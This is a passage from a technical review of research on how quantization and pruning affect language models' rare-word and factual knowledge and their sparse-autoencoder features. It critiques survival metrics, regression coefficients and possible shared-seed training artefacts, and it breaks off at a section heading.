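Newer work extends the result to other kinds of compression. *Beyond Variance* (2026) reports that compression by singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions along which activations vary most, preserves grammar but loses factual recall. *ACE-Compression* (2026) addresses rarity more directly by comparing a test of broad academic knowledge with a test of more obscure knowledge about particular people and characters. Most compressed models kept more of their original score on the academic test, and the gap was modest under quantization but wider under sparse compression. The two tests use different questions, though, so rarity may not be the only reason for the gap.

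### Rare words in small quantized models

Singh and colleagues tested 27 quantized builds, which are publicly available compressed versions of language models. The builds had between 0.35 and 14 billion weights, and each came at several levels, from 16 bits per weight in most cases down to about 2.6. The researchers asked every build to define 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite", and in a separate test to write sentences containing each word.

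This evidence is about quantization, which only rounds the weights, not pruning. Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization damages classes less unevenly than pruning does, but they compared it with 90% pruning, which lowered accuracy much more. Their 8-bit networks and their 30% pruned networks both averaged 76.46% accuracy, yet quantization affected 119 classes and pruning affected 68. So quantization can also do uneven damage, but that doesn't mean the two methods damage the same things.

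At the strongest quantization available, all eight builds with fewer than two billion weights fell 20% to 67% from their original scores on defining words. Most of them could still use the words in sentences. Granite-4.0-H-1B, an IBM model, originally defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After quantization it answered that this was not a recognised English word, but still wrote a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

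Defining a word is harder than repeating it, so Singh and colleagues ran two checks to separate rarity from difficulty. They asked for definitions of 100 common words and checked whether losses were largest among the rarest of the 429 words. The table shows the six builds for which they give full figures. The last two columns count only words that the build defined correctly before quantization.

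| Build | Change, rare words | Change, common words | Lost, rarest third | Lost, least rare third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | −41.8% | +3.9% | 58% | 34% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | −43.6% | −12.0% | 57% | 37% |
| LFM2-1.2B | −29.8% | −13.4% | 51% | 21% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −49.0% | −7.6% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.1% | −29.6% | 73% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −66.6% | −36.7% | 80% | 53% |

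Losses were greater for rare words than for common words in all eight small builds, significantly so in six. The comparison among rare words is probably the best evidence for the redundancy view, because it holds the task constant and excludes words the build had never learned. The main exception is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which lost rarer and less rare words at the same rate.

Larger models mostly kept their definitions. Of the 18 builds with at least three billion weights, 14 lost no more than 14.1%. Three of the others stopped working, and the fourth, Phi-4-mini, became much worse at both tasks. Redundancy would explain the effect of size if larger models have room for more copies. Two of the robust builds are mixture-of-experts models, which store seven or eight billion weights but use only about one to one and a half billion for each token. One lost 9% of its definitions and the other lost none.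 This suggests, from only two models, that rare words are protected by the number of weights a model stores rather than the number it uses for each token.

Singh and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. They point out that this type of quantization gives extra precision to the weights that read in and write out tokens, which may be why the quantized builds could still use words they could no longer define.

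### The opposite result for popular facts

Wu and colleagues tested whether compression damages knowledge of obscure facts before popular ones and found that it usually damaged knowledge of popular facts more. They applied eleven compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Seven of the methods were forms of pruning. Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT removed scattered weights, while other versions of Wanda and SparseGPT kept a fixed number of weights in each small group. The remaining two methods removed whole layers. Pruning accounted for 23 of the 35 settings for each model, and none of the pruned models were trained afterwards. In these respects, the experiment resembles Borobia and colleagues' much more closely than Singh and colleagues' does.

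The main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. Wu and colleagues ranked the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page and split them into three equal groups. They then calculated each group's retention, which is accuracy after compression divided by accuracy before. Obscure facts had higher retention than popular ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and setting. On a second test, Head-to-Tail, obscure facts had higher retention in 82 of 105.

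The gap was generally larger under pruning than under quantization. With half of the weights removed individually, retention of obscure facts was 16.5 to 28.4 percentage points above the model's overall retention on PopQA, and retention of popular facts was 1.3 to 13.8 points below it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pruning removes rare facts because they are absent from the sample text, since Wu and colleagues gave Wanda and SparseGPT a sample of only about 16,000 tokens, in which few of the obscure subjects can have appeared.

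Singh and colleagues say that the two results don't conflict, because Wu and colleagues used word-independent popularity and larger models, in a size range where Singh and colleagues' own builds were robust. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing, because the larger models were not robust to the pruning that Wu and colleagues applied. After Wanda pruning at 30%, Llama lost 22.6% of the PopQA answers it had previously got right, and at 50% it lost 54.7%.

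### Does a low starting accuracy explain it?

Retention can be misleading when a model knew little to begin with. Llama originally answered 26% of the PopQA questions correctly, and it did about 30 percentage points better on popular subjects than on the two more obscure groups. Its accuracy was therefore very roughly 46% on popular subjects and 16% on obscure ones.

Suppose that six percentage points of accuracy in each group come from lucky guesses, such as answering "football" whenever a question asks which sport someone plays, and that compression does not affect these guesses. Stored knowledge then accounts for the other 40 points on popular facts and 10 points on obscure ones. If compression erases half of the popular knowledge, accuracy falls from 46% to 26%, a retention of 57%. If it erases 60% of the obscure knowledge, accuracy falls from 16% to 10%, a retention of 63%. Obscure facts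 would appear to survive better even though compression had erased a larger share of them.

Wu and colleagues' second measure helps a little. They counted how many of the questions that the original model answered correctly the compressed model got wrong. (Their formula divides by all the questions in a group, but the reported losses of up to 99% are possible only if they divided by the original model's correct answers.) Popular facts had the higher loss in 93 of 105 combinations on PopQA, but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. This measure excludes questions that the model starts getting right after compression, but not guesses that were right both before and after.

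The middle group is some evidence against the low-accuracy explanation. Before pruning, Llama was about as inaccurate on these questions as on those about obscure subjects. Yet when Wu and colleagues removed 5% of its layers, it lost 38–40% of its correct answers in both the middle and popular groups, and only 19.1% in the obscure group. Low accuracy alone can't explain that difference, but guessing could if the questions about obscure subjects happen to have fewer possible answers. Comparing the groups within each type of question would test this.

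Obscure facts have a consistent advantage on PopQA, for reasons that are not clear, but on Head-to-Tail their advantage disappears under the stricter measure. These results are enough to reject the claim that models always lose rare knowledge first when compressed, but they don't establish that popular knowledge is generally more fragile.

### From lost answers to lost features

Compression would not necessarily lose rare features first, even if Singh and colleagues are right that it erases rare words first, at least in small models.

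"Rare" refers to very different frequencies in the two kinds of study. The median word on Singh and colleagues' rare list occurs about once in 4.6 million words. Borobia and colleagues trained each SAE on 1.5 million tokens, so most of these words probably never appeared, and an SAE cannot learn a feature for a word that is absent from its training data. Even the median word on the common list occurs only about once in 10,000 words. A feature that fired only on that word would fire on about 0.01% of tokens, which would make it rare in the SAE experiment, where the average feature in the Gemma 3 dictionary fires on 0.69%.

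The other problem is that an answer depends on many features at once. To define "dirge", a model might need one feature specific to the word and nine frequent ones, for things like music, sadness and the form of a definition. Suppose pruning does more damage to frequent features, as Borobia and colleagues claim, so that each frequent feature still works 95% of the time and the rare one 99% of the time. Suppose also that the model has one route to the rare definition but two independent routes to a common one, and that a route works only if all ten of its features do.

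| | Features on each route | Chance that a route works | Routes | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1 rare, 9 frequent | 0.99 × 0.95⁹ = 62% | 1 | 62% |
| Common word | 10 frequent | 0.95¹⁰ = 60% | 2 | 1 − 0.40² = 84% |

The model fails on the rare word 38% of the time, against 16% for the common word, even though the rare feature is the best preserved. Most of those failures come from frequent features. Real features don't fail independently, but the example shows that pruning can favour both rare features and common answers.

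A compressed model can also give wrong answers without losing any features. For example, the correct definition of a rare word might score 10 and the best wrong one 9.5, while for a common word the scores are 10 and 6. If compression weakens every feature behind the correct answers by 10% and leaves the wrong answers alone, both correct scores fall to 9. The model then gets the rare word wrong but still gets the common word right. All these features would count as surviving under Duan's test, because uniform weakening doesn't change the correlation.

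Singh and colleagues suggest that blurred features may remain usable individually but become unreliable in combination, and that the model may get rare definitions right by a smaller margin than common ones. They left the necessary measurements to future work.

It is just as unsafe to assume that a model's features have survived because its behaviour has. If a model can perform a skill in several ways, it can lose many features and still perform it. Jin and colleagues found that models could still learn from their prompts at 60% sparsity, but this could happen even if pruning had destroyed many of the frequent features involved. Wu and colleagues' results also provide little support for Borobia and colleagues, because a model that forgets a popular fact may have lost a frequent feature, a rare one, or none at all.

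## The case that signal strength decides which features survive

Duan attributes the poorer survival of frequent features to weak firing, whereas Borobia and colleagues blame shared weights. In Duan's account, compression disturbs the model's activations, and features that fire strongly survive this better than weak ones. If compression shifts activations by about 1, a feature that usually fires at 20 hardly changes, but one that usually fires at 2 becomes unreliable. Firing rate would then be linked to survival only because frequent features tend to fire weakly.

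The evidence for the signal-strength account is stronger than any yet published for the shared-weights explanation. It is less clear how much of the link between firing rate and survival comes from the features themselves, because the score Duan uses also depends on how often a feature fires.

### Reading two models with one dictionary

Duan used the same frozen SAE on each model and its compressed version, so differences between SAE training runs can't explain changes in the features. Comparing the original model with itself gave every feature a correlation of 1, so the method finds no damage when the model is unchanged.

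Duan tested Pythia-70M on 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text with a public SAE for layer 4. For Gemma 2 2B, Duan used 500,000 tokens and an SAE for layer 12 from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs.

Most of the study concerns rounding. For each output of a layer, Duan divided the size of the largest weight into equal steps and rounded all of that output's weights to the nearest step. There are 127 steps at 8 bits, 31 at 6 bits and 7 at 4 bits. For comparison, Duan removed the smallest weights in each matrix until the model's perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit version. This meant removing 17.5% of the weights in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma.

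The table shows the change in perplexity, the share of features that survived (a correlation above 0.9) and the share that Duan calls damaged (below 0.5).

| Compression | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 bits | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
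| 6 bits | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +71.2% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +371% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |
| Magnitude pruning | +13.5% | 61.0% | 0.3% | +6.1% | 38.6% | 0.2% |

Features fade gradually as the rounding gets coarser, as expected if a growing disturbance overwhelmed weaker features before stronger ones. At 6 bits, nearly all the features counted as lost are still recognisable, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9.

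Survival rates depend heavily on the threshold. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features score above 0.8, but only 44% score above 0.95. Gemma's median score is 0.903, almost exactly at the cut-off, so a slightly stricter threshold would have counted most of its features as lost.

Survival also depends on the layer. In the same 6-bit Pythia, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Errors from earlier layers may build up by layer 4, although the two layers also have different dictionaries.

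Perplexity is a poor guide to which features survive. Rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity but pushed 18.7% of its features below 0.9. When Duan repeated the perplexity test with longer passages, perplexity still improved at 7 bits, and the 4.0% rise in perplexity at 6 bits became a 3.5% fall.

Coarser measurements can miss the change too. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic effect on neurons under 4-bit and 8-bit quantization. One of their measures, the number of neurons that hardly ever activate, stayed about the same. That count would not change if neurons still fired but less accurately.

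### Pruning and rounding damage the same features

Duan found that pruning and rounding harm nearly the same features. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features lost under both methods divided by the number lost under at least one, was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. If the two methods had removed features independently, it would have been about 0.24 in Pythia and 0.37 in Gemma. Duan also ranked all features by how much each method disturbed them, and the rank correlation between the methods was 0.98 in both models.

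The overlap in Gemma is about as large as it could be. Rounding left 48.7% of features at or below the threshold, and pruning left 61.4%. If every feature that failed under rounding had also failed under pruning, the overlap would have been 48.7 / 61.4, or 0.793. Duan reports 0.792, so nearly all the features that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

Rounding changes almost every weight in the layers it affects, so relying on only a few weights doesn't protect a feature from it. Yet the ranking of features hardly changes, which is hard to reconcile with Borobia and colleagues' explanation.

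The two methods overlap, however, because rounding also prunes the very smallest weights. At 6 bits, it sets a weight to zero if it is smaller than about 1/62 of the largest weight for the same output. The comparison also covers only one light level of magnitude pruning, and rules such as Wanda remove different weights. Duan used the same dictionary and the same text to read both compressed models. If certain features tend to score low however the model is disturbed, that alone would make the two rankings more similar.

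The one difference between pruning and rounding was that pruning damaged more of Gemma's features at every firing rate, with the largest gap among the most frequent features. Some of this is because the pruned model had slightly higher perplexity, so the two models were not perfectly matched. But some of the extra harm to frequent features may be specific to removing weights.

### Do strong features survive?

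To predict which features would survive rounding to 6 bits, Duan used four statistics from the original model: how rarely a feature fires, its mean activation, its peak activation and the ratio of peak to mean. A logistic regression on the logarithms of these reached an AUC of 0.92 in Pythia and 0.97 in Gemma. Duan tested the predictions on features left out of the fit, but these came from the same model under the same compression.

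Peak activation was the best single predictor of whether a feature survived. Duan sorted features into four equal groups by peak activation. In Pythia, survival rose from 13% in the lowest group to 96% in the highest. In Gemma, it rose from 5% to 92%.

Differences that large strongly support the idea that weak features are more vulnerable to pruning, but peak activation is an imperfect measure of strength because a feature that fires more often has more chances to reach a high value. Suppose two features' activations follow the same normal distribution when they fire, but one feature fires 500 times in the test text and the other 50,000 times. The rare feature's peak will be about 3.0 standard deviations above its mean, and the frequent feature's about 4.2. Frequent features survived less well despite this advantage, so something else must make them more vulnerable.

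The largest activations also dominate the correlation. A feature might fire 1,000 times in 500,000 tokens, 10 times at strength 30 and 990 times at strength 1. If compression silenced all 990 weaker firings and left the other 10 unchanged, the correlation would still be about 0.95. Duan would count the feature as surviving even though it had lost 99% of its firings. Real features may rarely be this lopsided, but some high-peak features could score well because of a few tokens.

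Another problem is that strength matters only relative to the disturbance from pruning. Doubling a feature's encoder weights doubles its peak response to its usual input, but also doubles its response to any error in that input, so the feature is no safer.

Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, measured how much compression disturbed each feature separately. Yeung compressed stored activations rather than weights, using layer 6 of GPT-2 and a TopK SAE that keeps the 32 largest scores on each token. A feature's margin is the gap between its score and the largest score that missed the top 32. A disturbance smaller than the margin usually changes only how strongly the feature fires, while a larger one can push the feature out of the top 32 or let in one that should have stayed silent.

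Yeung used the margins and the typical size of the error to predict how much each feature's activations would change. For the 11 storage formats whose errors looked like random noise, the predicted and actual rankings of features had a median correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for the best single statistic (peak, mean or firing rate). This is better evidence for the general idea than Duan's regression, because Yeung derived the prediction from how the SAE operates instead of fitting it to the features that survived.

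The method worked less well for the three formats that removed part of the signal, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.88, and in two cases a single statistic did slightly better. The close agreement between pruning and rounding in Duan's experiment suggests that light pruning acts much like noise, even though pruning, like these formats, removes something.

Gupte and colleagues' comparison of pruning rules provides some support for this view. Magnitude pruning disturbed activations the most and also harmed the SAE's performance the most.

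Heavy compression probably needs a different explanation. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, rounded Llama-3.1-8B to 4 and 2 bits and compared the main directions of the resulting errors with those of the original activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits. They describe the 4-bit error as similar to random noise that blurs information as it passes through the model. At 2 bits, the model could not process information correctly even when they restored the correct activations.

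Even the 4-bit error isn't random in direction. Zhou and colleagues compared 50 directions from each set, and two random sets of 50 in the model's 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of only about 0.01. Treating the error as independent noise is therefore a simplification for moderate rounding, and we have little reason to trust that assumption for models that no longer work. Those would include several of Borobia and colleagues' pruned models, such as Gemma 3 at 50% sparsity. Strong features might still do better in such models, but nobody has shown that they do.

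### What the rarity coefficient measures

Duan's regression appears to show that rarity is very important. After Duan rescaled the predictors to have the same spread, rarity had the largest coefficient in both models:

| Predictor | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity (minus the log of the firing rate) | 4.52 | 17.84 |
| Log of mean activation | 2.72 | 9.79 |
| Log of peak activation | 1.66 | 4.14 |
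| Log concentration | −1.67 | −8.16 |

A positive coefficient means that a higher value of the predictor goes with better survival. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that a rare feature survives much better than a frequent one with the same mean and peak. Duan reasonably warns against concluding that rarity is the main cause, because the predictors are correlated, and concludes only that rare features are no more fragile than frequent ones after controlling for the other statistics.

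The mean in this regression is an average over all tokens, including those on which the feature is silent. If f is the firing rate and m is the average strength when the feature fires, the overall mean is f × m. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log m = log(overall mean) − log f

The last term, −log f, is what Duan calls rarity. So if two features have the same overall mean, the rarer one must fire more strongly. For example, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens at strength 2 has an overall mean of 0.02, and so does one that fires on 0.1% of tokens at strength 20. A regression that holds the overall mean fixed attributes any effect of that tenfold difference in strength to rarity.

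A second complication is that log concentration equals log peak activation minus log mean activation, and both of those are already in the regression. The data therefore cannot determine separate coefficients for the three. Raising the coefficients on mean and concentration and lowering the one on peak by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Duan's fit penalises large coefficients, which selects one of these equivalent solutions.

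Splitting the concentration term between peak and mean removes the duplication. Duan does not do this or report how widely each predictor varies, so the figures here are rough and assume that all four vary equally. In Gemma, the negative coefficient on concentration raises the coefficient on log mean by 8.16 to 17.95, compared with 17.84 for rarity. In Pythia, the coefficients are 4.39 for log mean and 4.52 for rarity.

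When these coefficients are equal, the two terms combine into log m, and firing rate has no effect of its own. On this reading of the regression, features survive if they fire strongly, and the apparent benefit of rarity was due to firing strength. The predictors probably do not vary equally, so the near-perfect match may be partly luck. Duan's per-feature results are public, so anyone could check this by replacing the overall mean with m and refitting the regression.

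This would also explain why frequent features survive less well in Duan's experiment, if they fire more weakly than rare ones. That is an assumption, because Duan does not report average firing strength at different firing rates.

Yeung's results suggest that firing rate alone may be a poor predictor of survival. In a separate test with retrained SAEs, firing rate predicted which features would survive compressed storage with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.57, against about 0.75 for mean activation and 0.71 for peak activation. If anything, frequent features did better. With 4-bit storage, 38% of features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens survived, compared with about 54% of the 201 features that fired on more than 2%. Compressing stored activations differs from pruning weights, but rare features had no advantage under at least this kind of compression.

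### How the score can penalise frequent features

Correlation depends on firing rate even when compression disturbs every feature equally. The derivation below is original and does not come from Duan.

Suppose a feature fires on a share f of tokens. When it fires, its activation has mean m and standard deviation s, and otherwise it is zero. Suppose also that compression adds independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ only on the tokens where it fires.

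1. The variance of the original activations is f(m² + s²) − f²m². This equals f × V, where V = s² + (1 − f)m².
2. The noise adds f × σ² to the variance, so the variance after compression is f × (V + σ²).
3. Because the noise is independent of the original activations, the covariance of the two series is just the original variance, f × V.
4. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the correlation:

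correlation = √(V / (V + σ²))

Firing rate, f, enters through the term (1 − f)m². Most of a rare feature's variance comes from the difference between firing and not firing, which is barely affected by noise in how strongly the feature fires. A feature that is nearly always on has little of this variance, so its score depends on smaller differences in strength from token to token, which the same noise can easily obscure.

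If compression affects two features identically whenever they fire, with m = 2, s = 1 and σ = 1, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens scores 0.91 and survives, while one that fires on 90% scores 0.76 and does not.

The lower score is arguably fair, because a feature that is almost always active may carry information only through its exact strength. But survival rates would then measure two different kinds of accuracy, since a rare feature would be judged on whether it still fires on the right tokens and a frequent one on whether it still fires at the right strength.

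The bias also mainly affects very frequent features. With the same numbers, the score falls only from 0.913 at a firing rate of 0.1% to 0.906 at 10%, and does not drop below 0.9 until the rate exceeds 18%. Few features fire that often. In Yeung's GPT-2 dictionary, only 201 of the 4,860 features that passed the minimum firing rate fired on more than 2% of tokens. So the bias could make a few very frequent features look fragile, but it is unlikely to explain a decline in survival across the whole range of firing rates. It would matter most when many features are close to the threshold, as they were in Gemma at 6 bits.

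It also cannot explain Borobia and colleagues' results directly, because they compared decoder directions rather than activations.

### How false firings penalise rare features

The calculation above assumes that a feature stays inactive on every token where it was inactive before. If compression sometimes makes it fire on the wrong tokens, the bias reverses, because a rare feature has far more tokens on which it can misfire and few correct firings to outweigh the mistakes.

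A feature that fires on 0.1% of 500,000 tokens fires 500 times. If compression makes it fire on one in a thousand of the tokens where it was silent, it gains about 500 false firings, as many as it had correct ones. At the same error rate, a feature that fires on half of all tokens would gain only 250 false firings, against 250,000 correct ones.

The table extends the original calculation. It keeps the earlier values of m, s and σ and sets the strength of each false firing to 1, half the average strength of a correct one.

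| Firing rate | No false firings | False firings on 0.1% of silent tokens | False firings on 1% of silent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

If features fire falsely on 1% of the tokens where they should be silent, the rarest feature in the table goes from the best score to the worst. In practice, rare features may misfire less often than frequent ones, because they may be far from firing on most text. But a small difference in the rate of false firings is enough to change which features appear to survive.

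Neuroscientists have a related problem when they compare pairs of neurons. *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex* notes that because a neuron either fires or does not, there is a limit to how strongly two neurons can correlate, and this limit is lower when they fire rarely. The paper also found that the limit did not fully explain why correlations increased with firing rate, though *When do correlations increase with firing rates in recurrent networks?* points out that not every experiment finds such an increase.

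False firings are probably uncommon under light compression, since the rarest features in Duan's sample did well, but they could matter much more under heavy compression. When Yeung stored activations in a crude 4-bit format, typically 84% of the squared error in features that fell below 0.9 came from tokens on which the feature fired in only one of the two versions. This includes missed firings as well as false ones. Duan compared survival at different firing rates only for 6-bit rounding and light pruning, so the advantage of rare features might shrink or reverse in a more heavily compressed model.

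Reporting two more numbers for each feature would do much to resolve this: the share of its original firings that remain after compression, and the share of its firings after compression that are new. Neither gives extra weight to a few very large activations, and together they would distinguish a feature that now rarely fires from one that now fires on almost any input.

### The rarest features are missing

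Duan excludes features with a firing rate below 0.1%, so the study covers only 7,144 of the 16,384 features in the Gemma dictionary (44%) and 5,688 of the 32,768 in the Pythia dictionary (17%).

The cut-off is sensible because rarer features fire too few times to give a stable correlation, as Yeung, who used the same one, explains. In Duan's Gemma sample, a feature at the cut-off fires 500 times, and one a hundred times rarer would fire about five times. A single false or missed firing could change whether the rarer feature counted as surviving.

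But the cut-off means that many of Duan's "rare" features are not very rare. Sorting the whole Gemma dictionary into five equal groups by firing rate, as Borobia and colleagues did with theirs, would put the two rarest groups and most of the third below the cut-off. Some of those features may never fire, so the comparison is rough. Still, Duan mostly compared very frequent features with moderately frequent ones. The results support the observation that the most frequent features do badly, but they cannot confirm or refute the claim that the rarest do especially well.

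Rare features do not seem to be unreliable before compression. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied a much larger dictionary for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They asked a language model to write texts similar to those that make a feature fire, then checked how often the feature fired on the new texts. Across 2,061 features, the correlation between this reliability and firing rate was only −0.06. They required 15 examples of each feature from two million tokens, so their minimum firing rate was more than a hundred times lower than Duan's. They did not compress the model, though, and a feature that works reliably in the original could still be easy to disturb.

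Testing the missing features would mostly require more text. With five million tokens instead of 500,000, a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens would fire 500 times, which is the current minimum.

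## Whether the pattern comes from training both dictionaries from the same random start

Borobia and colleagues' survival rates are strangely high. When they trained two SAEs on the same model from different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features in one had a match in the other. But when they compared an SAE for an unpruned model with one for a lightly pruned version, 50% to 80% of features had a match. Pruning a model shouldn't make its features easier to find again, so the SAEs compared across pruning probably share something that SAEs trained from different seeds don't.

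Some or all of the apparent robustness of rare features could come from how SAEs train, and the most likely source is the random starting point. If both SAEs began from the same random directions, a feature that barely moved during training would have a match whether or not the pruned model still used it. Rare features receive the fewest updates, so they are the most likely to stay where they started.

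### What the seed comparison shows

Borobia and colleagues treat the match rate between seeds, 2.8% on average, as a floor. Survival at low sparsity is 18 to 29 times higher, so they conclude that they are measuring effects of pruning rather than variability in SAE training.

But two SAEs trained on the same model should match at least as well as two trained on different models, if everything else is equal. The match rate between seeds should therefore be a ceiling on the survival rate, and survival rates far above it suggest that something else differed. The oddest case is Llama, where 51.1% of features still had a match after magnitude pruning at 50% left the model useless. Two SAEs trained on the intact Llama from different seeds shared only 2.3%.

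Borobia and colleagues write that all comparisons across conditions use seed 0 "as the reference". This probably means that they compared the seed-0 SAE of the unpruned model with the seed-0 SAE of each pruned model, but they don't say so. They also don't say whether the seed sets the starting weights, the order of the training text or both. The shared start is therefore an inference from the match rates, though their released code should show whether it is correct.

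The same problem came up in *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matched features between SAEs from different layers of Gemma 2, using Google's Gemma Scope collection. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that Google's researchers told them every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the successful matching probably depended on this.

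Starting both dictionaries from the same random values may make it easier to attribute differences between them to pruning. SAE training can end in many different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well, and a shared start may lead both runs to the same one. The matches are misleading only if features match because they never moved from their starting values.

### How a feature could match without surviving

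In a TopK SAE, the gradient of the reconstruction error for a feature's decoder direction d_j on one token is

−2 · z_j · (x − x̂)

where z_j is the feature's activation and x − x̂ is the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the feature doesn't fire, z_j is zero and so is the gradient. The encoder weights likewise receive a gradient only when the feature is among the 64 that fire. An artefact could then arise as follows:

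1. Both SAEs begin with the same random direction for entry number 500.
2. Entry 500 rarely fires in either model, so training seldom updates it.
3. Its direction stays near the random start in both SAEs.
4. The two directions are close to each other, so the entry counts as a surviving feature.

The table shows how often a feature would receive an update in 20,000 steps, the length of most of Borobia and colleagues' runs. It assumes batches of 2,048 tokens, the smallest they used, and a constant firing rate. The SAEs saw the same 1.5 million tokens dozens of times, so the last column gives the number of different tokens that would activate the feature.

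| Firing rate | Batches in which the feature fires | Batches with an update, out of 20,000 | Different tokens that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2% | 405 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 19% | 3,700 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 87% | 17,400 | 1,500 |
| 1% | practically all | 20,000 | 15,000 |

A feature can move away from its starting direction during training and still match across the two SAEs. Suppose its final direction in each SAE has a cosine similarity of c with its starting direction, and the two runs moved it in unrelated directions. The final directions then have a cosine similarity of c² with each other. To pass the 0.7 threshold, c must be at least 0.84, so each run can turn the feature by up to 33°. If the two runs move it in similar directions, each can turn it further.

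Survival rates alone can't rule this out. In the extreme case where the decoder directions never changed during training, two SAEs with a shared start would have a survival rate of 100%, however badly pruning damaged the model.

### How far did the directions move?

Borobia and colleagues say the low match rate between seeds is expected for TopK SAEs with large dictionaries, but other researchers have found much higher rates.

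Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

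In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 fired on each token. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. *Position* (Song and colleagues, 2025), which urges researchers to prioritise consistent features, reports an average similarity score of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries from separate runs.

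Borobia and colleagues require matched features to be mutual nearest neighbours, which is a stricter rule than some of these studies use. This probably matters little, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that requiring one-to-one matches hardly changed which features counted as matched.

Too little training would explain the difference better. SAEs that stay close to their random starts will have a great deal in common if they share a seed and almost nothing if they don't, which is what Borobia and colleagues found.

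Borobia and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to only 0.00005. Multiplying it by the number of steps gives a crude measure of how far training can move the directions, and the result is 1.0, or 0.6 for Llama. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M at a learning rate twenty times higher. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used 20,000 steps, like Borobia and colleagues, but a learning rate six times higher.

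| SAEs | Learning rate × steps | Features matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues, three models | 0.6–1.0 | 1.1–3.9% |
| Lim and colleagues, after 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 15% |
| Delisle and Tan, five models | 6 | 47–63% |
| Lim and colleagues, after 1 billion tokens | 31 | 76% |

The figures for Lim and colleagues are shares of the features that had a match in both of the other seeds or in neither. The comparison is rough because the studies also differ in their models, dictionary sizes and schedules, and Borobia and colleagues gradually lowered their learning rate. Still, it suggests that Borobia and colleagues stopped training their SAEs when few features had settled.

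A shortage of text may have contributed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. The SAEs used BatchTopK, which limits how many features fire across a whole batch instead of for each token. The share of features with a close match in the 500-million-token run was 2.2% after training on 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. But Delisle and Tan also trained on only 5 million tokens, and about half of their features matched across seeds, so Borobia and colleagues' use of 1.5 million tokens is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

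In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far decoder directions moved from their starting positions during training. They used a JumpReLU SAE, in which each feature has its own learned threshold for firing. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most decoder directions had hardly moved. After 10%, their similarities to their starting directions still clustered near 0.8. On the crude measure above, 5% and 10% of training correspond to about 1.2 and 2.4, so Borobia and colleagues' SAEs may have finished training with most of their directions still near where they started.

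Ordinary quality checks might not reveal that an SAE's features have stayed close to their random starts. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions. With JumpReLU, these restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. With BatchTopK, a language model's descriptions of what made the features fire were almost as accurate as for ordinary SAEs (0.88 against 0.90). Borobia and colleagues' SAEs could therefore reconstruct activations tolerably well and contain interpretable features even if their decoder directions had moved little during training.

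This evidence makes it plausible that the whole dictionary moved little, but it doesn't support the claim that rare features moved less than frequent ones, because Korznikov and colleagues didn't sort the directions by firing rate.

### Would rare features really stay put?

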